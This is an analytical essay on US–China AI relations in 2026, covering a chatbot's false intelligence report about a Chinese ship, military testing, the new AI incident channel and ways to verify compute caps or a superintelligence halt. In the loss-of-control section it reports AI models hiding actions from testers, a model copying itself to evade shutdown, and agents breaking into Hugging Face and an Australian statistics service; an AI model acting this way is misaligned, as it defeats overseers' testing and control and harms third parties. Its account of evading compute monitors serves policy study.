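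People were involved at every stage. An analyst asked the question, officers received the answer and others planned the boarding, but they had no independent check on the chatbot's claim until the end. The second use of AI may have made this worse, because the report looked like an ordinary intelligence product, so readers could assume someone had checked it. Directive 3000.09 would probably not have helped, because it covers weapons, not chatbots for analysing intelligence. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking what the systems produce.

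The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", according to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). That may exaggerate the danger. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. Washington refused to apologise and many Chinese people still resent the incident, but no war followed. An armed boarding during a war could have gone worse, especially if the ship's crew had resisted.

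The error would have harmed both countries. The United States would have risked its own people because of a false report, and China would have had to decide how to respond. Both governments therefore had reason to want the problem fixed, and Washington did not need a request from Beijing to fix it.

Chinese analysts made a similar point in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's Global Times. Shen Yi of Fudan University said the two countries could work together, without sharing military models or sensitive data, to stop technical failures from becoming crises. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the old intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. The newspaper had a motive for publicising an American blunder, but either country could follow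 Tian's advice without losing any power.

### The school in Minab

AI's role in a much worse error is disputed. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing about 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says investigators found two main failures. Someone missed an analyst's note that the building was a school, and the military's targeting systems did not share information properly.

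Other press reports, citing American officials, also blame over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the Los Angeles Times account is right, better software might have found the note, so the disaster can be used to argue for more AI or for more cautious use of it. Either way, the military would have been better off with a system that showed the note to the people choosing targets.

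### What worries Chinese military writers?

Chinese military writers also worry that AI will not work as intended. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare. The Chinese defence experts who wrote them complained of poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and many doubted that current systems were trustworthy enough for combat. In an earlier CSET study, Ryan Fedasiuk found that some Chinese writers feared military AI could escalate a crisis.

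These experts were mostly trying to help China's armed forces fight better, which makes their concern about reliability more believable than similar statements in a speech aimed at foreigners. But they don't set policy, and their articles can't show how well China tests its weapons. The Chinese military also publishes much less about its rules than the Pentagon does.

The Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces itself, which gives it a political reason to want obedient weapons. But it also distrusts some of its officers. An official slogan, the "five incapables", criticises officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Leaders who believe their officers have these failings may prefer a machine's advice to an officer's judgement. Worries about control could therefore lead the Party to use more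 AI in command.

China has also raised the issue of human control in diplomacy. In 2018 it told UN talks on autonomous weapons that the systems of concern had five features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn to do things beyond what people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon. A ban limited to weapons with all five features would therefore require China to give up very little, as did the Lima promise on nuclear launch decisions.

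### Locks for nuclear weapons

Nuclear planners want a weapon to always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, a requirement they call "always/never". The two aims can conflict, since a lock that keeps out a thief might also delay a soldier who has lost the code.

In the late 1950s the United States based nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe. Members of Congress who visited found some of the weapons on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, then developed coded locks called permissive action links. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Some officers objected that the locks could cause delays in a war. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

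In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American safeguards in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. It isn't clear how much the Soviets copied. They had their own reasons to keep tight control of warheads, and for years they had stored many of them apart from the missiles.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to maintain and improve their precautions against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to tell each other about certain accidents. Each could still choose its own precautions and keep the details secret. They signed the agreement during the Vietnam War, eight months before the ABM Treaty, and neither had to give up any weapons.

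But in the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly refused a Chinese request for help with nuclear locks because officials feared the information would reveal too much about American weapons. By then, engineers had built the locks deep into the warheads to make them hard to bypass. This supports Bucknall and colleagues' point that the first locks were easy to discuss because they were simple. Similarly, the United States could tell China that AI systems need independent checks on their output, but showing China how a particular American system works would be far riskier.

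### How competition shortens testing

A commander has a reason to test a new weapon whatever the rival does, but the right amount of testing can depend heavily on the rival. Suppose the weapon has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would do 100 points of harm. Each month of testing halves that chance, so the first month prevents 5 points of expected harm, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. If each month of delay does 2 points of harm, the commander should test for two months. If war seems more likely and delay does 4 points of harm a month, one month is enough, and the remaining risk is 5 per cent instead of 2.5. At 6 points a month, the commander shouldn't test at all.

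The Pentagon has been acting as if delay has become more harmful. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from more than 90 people to 46. In January 2026 he released an AI strategy and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it had to fight China.

In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that has not kept up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had given its planners near-term deadlines.

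Faster approval is sometimes reasonable. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes an effort to shorten the Pentagon's long approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Soldiers may die in drone attacks while they wait an extra year for such a weapon. The military can also learn from using a few weapons in the field before it buys thousands. But a sense of emergency about China could lead officials to skip tests that a commander would otherwise want.

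Competition can also affect what the Pentagon asks of its suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive action against it. Anthropic had argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon presumably also wants reliable weapons, but it did not want a supplier to decide when they were reliable enough.

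### Reliable weapons are more powerful

Improving reliability can change the balance of military capability. If 60 per cent of an army's 1,000 attack drones work as intended, it has 600 working drones. Raising the rate to 90 per cent adds 300 more, the same gain as buying another 500 of the old drones. Better testing and training could give a country this advantage without new factories.

Safety rules can also make militaries more willing to build and deploy weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 set out a clear approval process and added no major limits on autonomous weapons, according to experts who spoke to Breaking Defense. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light". A project manager who knows which tests to pass may be more willing to build the weapon. Nuclear locks had a similar effect,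 since they made it less dangerous for the United States to keep weapons on allied bases.

Rivalry limits what safety advice militaries will share. The United States wants Chinese drones to obey Chinese commanders and not start an accidental war, but it doesn't want them to hit their targets more often. In a war it would also want to jam, deceive or hack them, so it has little reason to help China protect them from tampering. Advice on preventing unauthorised attacks is the easiest kind to share. Advice on recognising targets accurately might save civilians in Chinese operations, but it would also help those operations succeed.

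### Does military reliability help with loss of control?

Making a drone reliable is a different task from keeping control of a highly capable AI system. Trials can show how often a drone will fail in combat only if it behaves the same way in both settings, and a drone cannot detect that it is being tested. Some advanced models may behave differently during tests, as in TC260's examples of models that hid their actions from testers. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, even 3,000 trials without a failure might reveal little about what it will do later.

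Shutting down a capable model could also be much harder than recalling a drone. A drone eventually runs out of fuel, but a model that has copied itself to other computers could keep running after its operators switched off the original.

Some military work would still help. Protecting a model from enemy hackers also protects it from thieves, and independent checks on its output can catch both errors and deception. Armed forces have the money and motive to fund this research. But they usually test a system when they are about to buy or use it, and a model can do damage before then. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A military could insist on thoroughly tested weapons while a company in the same country lost control of a far more capable model that the military had never used.

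## What did the AI talks of 2026 separate from the rivalry?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other about serious AI accidents. They were still arguing over chips and copied models at the time. The agreement does not require either country to limit its AI, and by early December neither government had said publicly which accidents it would report.

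### Geneva and Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Diplomats and security officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both delegations used it partly to pursue the rivalry, with the Americans complaining about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

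The subject came up again when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. He also said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead.

If Bessent was right about China's motive, the talks depend on the American lead and could end if China caught up. But he had a reason to make this claim whether or not it was true, since many Americans who want to beat China are suspicious of negotiating with it. There is also a Cold War counterexample, since the Soviet Union agreed to freeze its offensive missiles in 1972, when it had more land-based missiles than the United States.

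### The New York talks

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important.

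Bessent called the meeting successful, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Li called it "not bad". China's state news agency listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

Greer kept chip controls out of the talks, although Roytburg describes looser controls as one of Xi's top requests that week. Twelve days earlier, according to Huxiu, three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. Beijing replied to the accusation but still sent its negotiators.

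CNN revealed the false report about the Chinese ship two days before the New York talks. Huxiu's commentator suggests, based on this timing, that the near miss led to the incident channel. The timing is weak evidence, because the United States was already preparing to raise AI. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 16 September that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" that weekend. However, American officials had known about the ship since the spring, so the near miss may have influenced them before it became public.

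### What did the two governments announce?

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Item 7 establishes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange planned for November. The two countries also agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

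The White House called the forum a Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses only "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected a meeting by November.

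Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he aimed to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release.

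| | Chinese list, 26 September | White House and Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings |
| **Incident channel** | Communication about AI incidents | Swift notice of a serious incident involving a country's own models |
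| **Testing before release** | Not mentioned | Exchange of best practices |
| **Keeping humans in charge** | Not mentioned | Exchange of best practices |
| **Limits on development** | None | None |

The different names could eventually cause trouble. If a Chinese company's ordinary chatbot gave hackers a way into an American bank, Beijing could say that the model was nowhere near superintelligent and that China had no duty to report the incident. Chinese officials would not have to follow Trump's looser use of the term.

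Neither government announced joint research, a limit on training or a rule about releasing models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that Bessent's speech contained no commitment to slow down. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Some of what Bessent described could still require care, because American testers who explained how they check a model for hacking skills might also teach Chinese developers something about building a model with those skills.

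Below its numbered list, the Chinese ministry also says that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The ministry does not connect this to AI, but a military line might be more useful than an AI channel in a case like that of the Chinese ship, when aircraft were already in the air. It would help only if the other side answered, and in February 2023 Beijing refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

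### Which accidents would they report?

A US–China channel for AI incidents needs a threshold for reporting, and a sensible one is hard to set. Huxiu cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which recorded 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026. If the two governments reported every such case, officials would receive about ten a day and would soon stop reading them. But reporting only threats to national security might exclude even the year's most alarming accident, that month's attack on Hugging Face, a private company.

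The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics service would also be a difficult case. The agent was American and the victim Australian, so China was not in danger, but Chinese officials might have wanted to know that such an agent could escape from a test.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what either should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

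Chinese commentators raised much the same questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes someone involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short in September, so the specifics would have to wait until November. The post says the two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It says they should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a country that fails to report.

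The last demand goes further than anything Bessent has proposed in public. It would also be hard to enforce, because neither government could easily tell if the other had kept quiet. A Huxiu commentator identifies a related dispute over who decides whether an incident is serious enough, and says China insists on reciprocity and does not want the United States to set the definition alone.

Self-interest would make governments report some accidents even without enforcement. Suppose an American AI agent escapes into the network of a Chinese power company. If there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing will mistake this for an attack and retaliate, doing 50 points of harm to the United States, the expected harm is 10 points. If a warning cuts the chance to 5 per cent, the expected harm falls to 2.5 points, so Washington should send the warning unless the embarrassment and the leaked information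 would do more than 7.5 points of harm.

If the agent never leaves the American laboratory, nobody in China can mistake it for an attack, so a warning has some downside for the United States and doesn't protect it from anything. China might learn a great deal from the near miss, but the United States would have little selfish reason to disclose it. A channel that relies on self-interest will therefore work best for accidents that have already crossed a border.

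Even then, the receiving government has to believe the warning. A country that had deliberately attacked a power company could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. A country telling the truth might have to prove it by sharing records of what the agent did, which could reveal how the model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that exposes nothing sensitive, though he expects distrust to get in the way.

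*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Routine calls about minor accidents could show each government how the other describes a failure and how quickly it replies. That would be a reason to start with a fairly low threshold for making a call.

### Did the November exchange take place?

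Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the AI Dialogue in November. On November 17, EconoTimes noted that they had not announced a date. A week later, in a column for the Chinese news site Caixin, Abiri (2026) still said only that the next dialogue was set for November.

Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count it as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met without saying so. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders met for an hour. Trump also wanted to talk about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and farm exports, so they are very unlikely to have settled reporting thresholds in that time.

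Bessent returned with the understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions, but apparently with no news about the incident channel. At the same summit, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The case that the talks were separate

The talks continued through several disputes that could have ended them. The accusations of copying came in September, and two more disputes followed in November. The US Commerce Department's new chip restrictions came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reports that they also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

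The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries. China News Service (2026) quotes the spokesperson, Mao Ning, as objecting to closed and exclusive groups and then saying that the two governments were in contact about the leaders' meeting. Xi went ahead with the meeting and greeted Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

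China also gave up a bargaining position. In Geneva its delegation had used the AI talks to complain about American restrictions, but in 2026 China accepted a forum whose agenda excluded the most important of them. If China had cared about AI accidents only as a way to regain access to chips, it would probably have refused to discuss accidents without also discussing chips.

Bessent also treated the two subjects as separate. He told his New York audience that the countries' interests "will not always coincide", and 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he wanted common goals to come before competing interests. Ten days later he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He evidently saw no contradiction between these positions, and they don't conflict when the goal is a phone line.

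### The case that they were not

The talks took place during a general thaw. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December. They agreed on tariff cuts and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Two governments trying this hard to get along would probably have kept talking about AI even without any special willingness to separate AI risk from the rivalry. The disputes they tolerated were also fairly familiar. China has faced American chip controls since 2022, and nothing in the autumn of 2026 angered it as much as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which stopped the climate talks.

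AI was also part of the trade negotiations. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said on 24 September that He and Bessent had held a first conversation about AI within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, whose eighth round had just ended. The ministry promised to continue the conversation in the same framework. It was the first only within that framework, since the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva.

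The arrangement has advantages, because He Lifeng and Bessent are senior, speak for their leaders and meet often, whereas the separate talks in Geneva ended after one round. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could now cancel the meeting where officials were supposed to discuss runaway agents. China may also have accepted the American proposal on AI partly to get the tariff cuts and a longer truce, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell. If it did, the AI agreement was one item in a bargain over trade.

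The strongest objection is that the agreement restrains nothing. Sceptics could have predicted every result of the talks, including the exclusion of chips and Trump's refusal to add guardrails, so the talks are no evidence for strong separability. They slightly support weak separability, because two rivals negotiated a measure against a shared danger, but the rivals have yet to show that they can keep to it.

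A better test of whether AI risk can be separated from the rivalry may come soon. If the trade truce lapses in January, or Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing will have to decide whether its officials should still answer a call about an escaped AI system.

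## Which AI measures would shift the US–China balance?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 does not limit what AI either country can build. A cap on computing power could hurt one country far more than the other. Many proposals fall between these two, and six questions help to sort them. Four come from a paper by Bucknall and colleagues on when rivals can safely do AI safety research together. The other two are about limits on AI, which the paper does not assess.

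### The dangers of working together

For any joint project, Bucknall and colleagues consider whether it would:

- make the most advanced AI more capable, whoever owns it
- help the rival more than oneself
- expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks
- let the rival do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

They rated four areas of work by how large these dangers are.

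| | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a door to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification research** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

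Verification research looks fairly safe because it involves checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and both sides can agree beforehand on what the check will reveal. Under the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, countries could observe each other's territory from the air only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The main danger is that a country could hide a flaw in a monitoring device it helps design, then use it to fake compliance. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

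Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They get the best ratings because they mostly record what both countries already know. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has done some of this work unofficially with Brookings, holding 14 rounds of talks since October 2019 and producing three reports on AI terminology. Countries can still use standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese actors have done so in telecommunications, though they consider this the exception.

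Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A partner could use a joint computing cluster for safety research to train a model for hacking, although the other partners would be more likely to notice this than if it happened on a private cluster.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. A good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model, and the same techniques can improve the product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber weapons also contain knowledge that neither government wants to share, while tests for false or biased answers contain much less of it.

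These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. They also leave out how much each kind of work would reduce AI risk, which matters a great deal in deciding what to negotiate.

### Sorting the proposals

Unlike joint research, limits restrict what AI countries can build, so it also matters whether a limit slows the leader more than the follower and whether each country can check that the other is complying. These two questions test the sceptics' third premise, that restraint is either lopsided or impossible to verify.

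The table applies all six questions to eight measures. The third column combines Bucknall and colleagues' four.

| Measure | Whom does it slow? | What could a rival gain from it? | Can each country check the other? | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident warnings** | Neither | Some details of how a model failed | Partly, since a government can keep quiet about an accident at home | Very small |
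| **Ban on AI-made biological weapons** | Neither, because both have renounced these weapons | Little, if the text stays general | Poorly, because a weapons laboratory can be small | Very small |
| **Shared risk thresholds** | Neither if voluntary; the leader if crossing one means stopping | Little | Only if each trusts the other's tests | Small if voluntary, larger if binding |
| **Exchange of evaluation methods** | Neither | Ways to get more out of a model, and perhaps weapons knowledge | Each can try out the methods it receives | Small, probably favouring the follower |
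| **Security of model weights** | Whoever relies more on stolen models | Hints about how the other protects its models | Perhaps, without seeing the weights | Small to moderate, favouring the leader |
| **On-site verification** | Neither directly | Training methods, customer data, evidence of shortages | It is itself a check | Depends on what inspectors see |
| **Compute cap** | Depends on the formula | The number and location of chips | Fairly well for large sites, poorly for small ones | Potentially large |
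| **Halt to superintelligence** | Mainly the leader, which has the better chance of getting there first | Much of what inspectors see in laboratories | With great difficulty | Large |

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which developers have to act, such as a model becoming able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Writing the threshold down puts neither country at a disadvantage. But a rule that developers must stop there until they have better safeguards would stop American companies first, as would any limit set above the level of today's best models.

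The two governments would also need someone to decide when a model has crossed the line. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and China has many interested agencies but none with clear authority to do so.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own defences secret. Better security would hinder terrorists everywhere, but it would also help the country with the most valuable models, currently the United States. It would do less for China, whose leading laboratories publish many of their weights.

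### How a compute cap divides the cost

A compute cap is the hardest measure to classify because its effect depends on the numbers involved. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 10, a slightly wider gap than most estimates for the United States and China.

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| **Common cap at 100, after the follower catches up** | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
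| **Freeze at present levels** | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| **Each country halves its total** | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 | 45 |
| **Each country gives up 5 units** | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 | 90 |

China would like the common cap best, since it could keep building until it caught up with the United States. The United States would prefer a freeze or an equal cut of 5 units, which would halve what China has even though it sounds fair.

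The effect of halving both countries' compute is harder to judge. If a clearly better model takes several times as much compute as the last one, the ratio between the two countries' compute matters most, and halving wouldn't change the balance. If power depends on how many more AI workers one country can run than the other, the absolute difference matters more, and halving would help China because the gap would shrink. American companies would also have to switch off ten times as many chips as Chinese companies would.

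The cap's effect on danger is separate from its effect on the US–China balance. Suppose a system that people can't control takes 60 units of compute to train, and today only the United States could build it. If both countries halved their compute, neither could. Under a common cap of 100 units, both eventually could, so the cap would end the US lead without removing the danger.

The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) objects to caps in general. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so treating it as a weapon that states can count and limit is a category error. It also argues that slowing everyone else while China tries to speed up gives China a "net advantage". The second argument applies to a common cap at 100, or to an agreement that China secretly breaks, but not to a freeze that both countries keep, which would hold China to a tenth of the leader's compute.

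A cap that lets the follower catch up also makes cheating more dangerous, because each country has less time to respond when the two are evenly matched. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first about 81 per cent of its progress comes from absorbing what the leader has already discovered, and there is less left to absorb as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Deterring it from a secret advance then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures are illustrative.

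### What inspectors could check and what they would learn

To enforce limits on AI, inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the company says it is and follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no secret ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

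Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually trust such a system, but that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people are ready sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. An employee can report a secret training run only if she knows about it and is willing to take the risk.

The methods differ greatly in how much they reveal. A power meter outside a computer reveals little about a company's models, but it isn't very good at detecting cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work an operator could run without the meter detecting it. Hidden work is hard to detect because the energy needed for a calculation varies with the number format and the chip's settings, which the operator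 controls. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster number format.

With the tightest restrictions, including letting inspectors re-run the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the share of work that an operator could hide to 5.9 per cent. If the same figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, its operator could still hide the work of about 5,900 chips. Re-running work also requires somebody to handle the company's model and data, so it improves detection but puts the company's secrets at greater risk.

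*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would turn all the traffic into hashes, which are short codes that show whether somebody has altered the data but don't let anyone read it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random, and the company would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

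This comes close to the kind of inspection Coe and Vaynman said a deal needs, one that catches cheating while revealing nothing else. But it is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. It would also do nothing about hidden data centres, and somebody would have to search the declared data centre for secret transmitters.

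Chips that monitor themselves could provide more detail, but they are further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware-based methods and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. He cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If work started now, enough data centres would have them by mid-2032 at the earliest. Some designs would also let an outside authority switch chips off remotely. Since American companies design most of the best chips, Beijing would surely worry about who could do this.

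Human inspectors could start much sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work logs. Their presence would make it very hard for those companies to run large secret projects. It would also expose American methods and Chinese chip shortages, the secrets each country most wants to keep, so it would probably shift the balance more than any other verification method.

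Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that, as a last resort, states could turn off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This is the most drastic limit, but in one way the easiest to inspect, because a chip without power reveals nothing about a company's models. The drawback is that states would lose the income and medical advances the chips could have produced.

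Hidden chips are a problem for all these methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding undeclared ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Its public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total, although governments with spies and better satellites could find more.

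A treaty can be useful even if some violations go undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests aiming to make violations many times more difficult, for instance by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take over 25 years.

### A halt to superintelligence

For several years, researchers have been drafting treaties to stop the most dangerous AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed recent draft is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what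 DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep using existing models.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through a council in which each had a veto. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips running at full speed would need two years to reach the banned level. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, to address the problem Finke raised about compute caps.

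The limit of 16 chips is far below what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach the banned level in 28 hours. Governments would therefore depend heavily on tracking chips from the factory, and on informers to find those already sold.

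The research ban would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research, so governments could interview many of them. Barnett points out that interviews would work far less well once AI systems do the research, and they already do a growing share of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that studies of how to catch violators could also help them evade detection.

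Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American technological lead and risk leaks through verification. They may somewhat overstate the loss of the lead. American companies could keep using their better models and would have far more chips to run them on. That would be a considerable advantage if Ding is right that power comes mostly from wide use of technology. But new models in both countries would face the same limit, and the United States would give up its better chance of reaching superintelligence first.

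They defend this by arguing that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that a slowdown by one country achieves little. A Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and somebody else might catch up a couple of years into a US–China pause without global enforcement. Whether Washington should accept their terms depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, since the treaty requires more than any other measure in the table.

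A long halt might also become less stable with time. Gan applies his model to "Plan A", a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In his main example, each country has enough reason to cooperate until month 18.9. Data centres keep growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the old frontier ever faster, until monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period of cooperation to month 31.8, about half of the planned five years.

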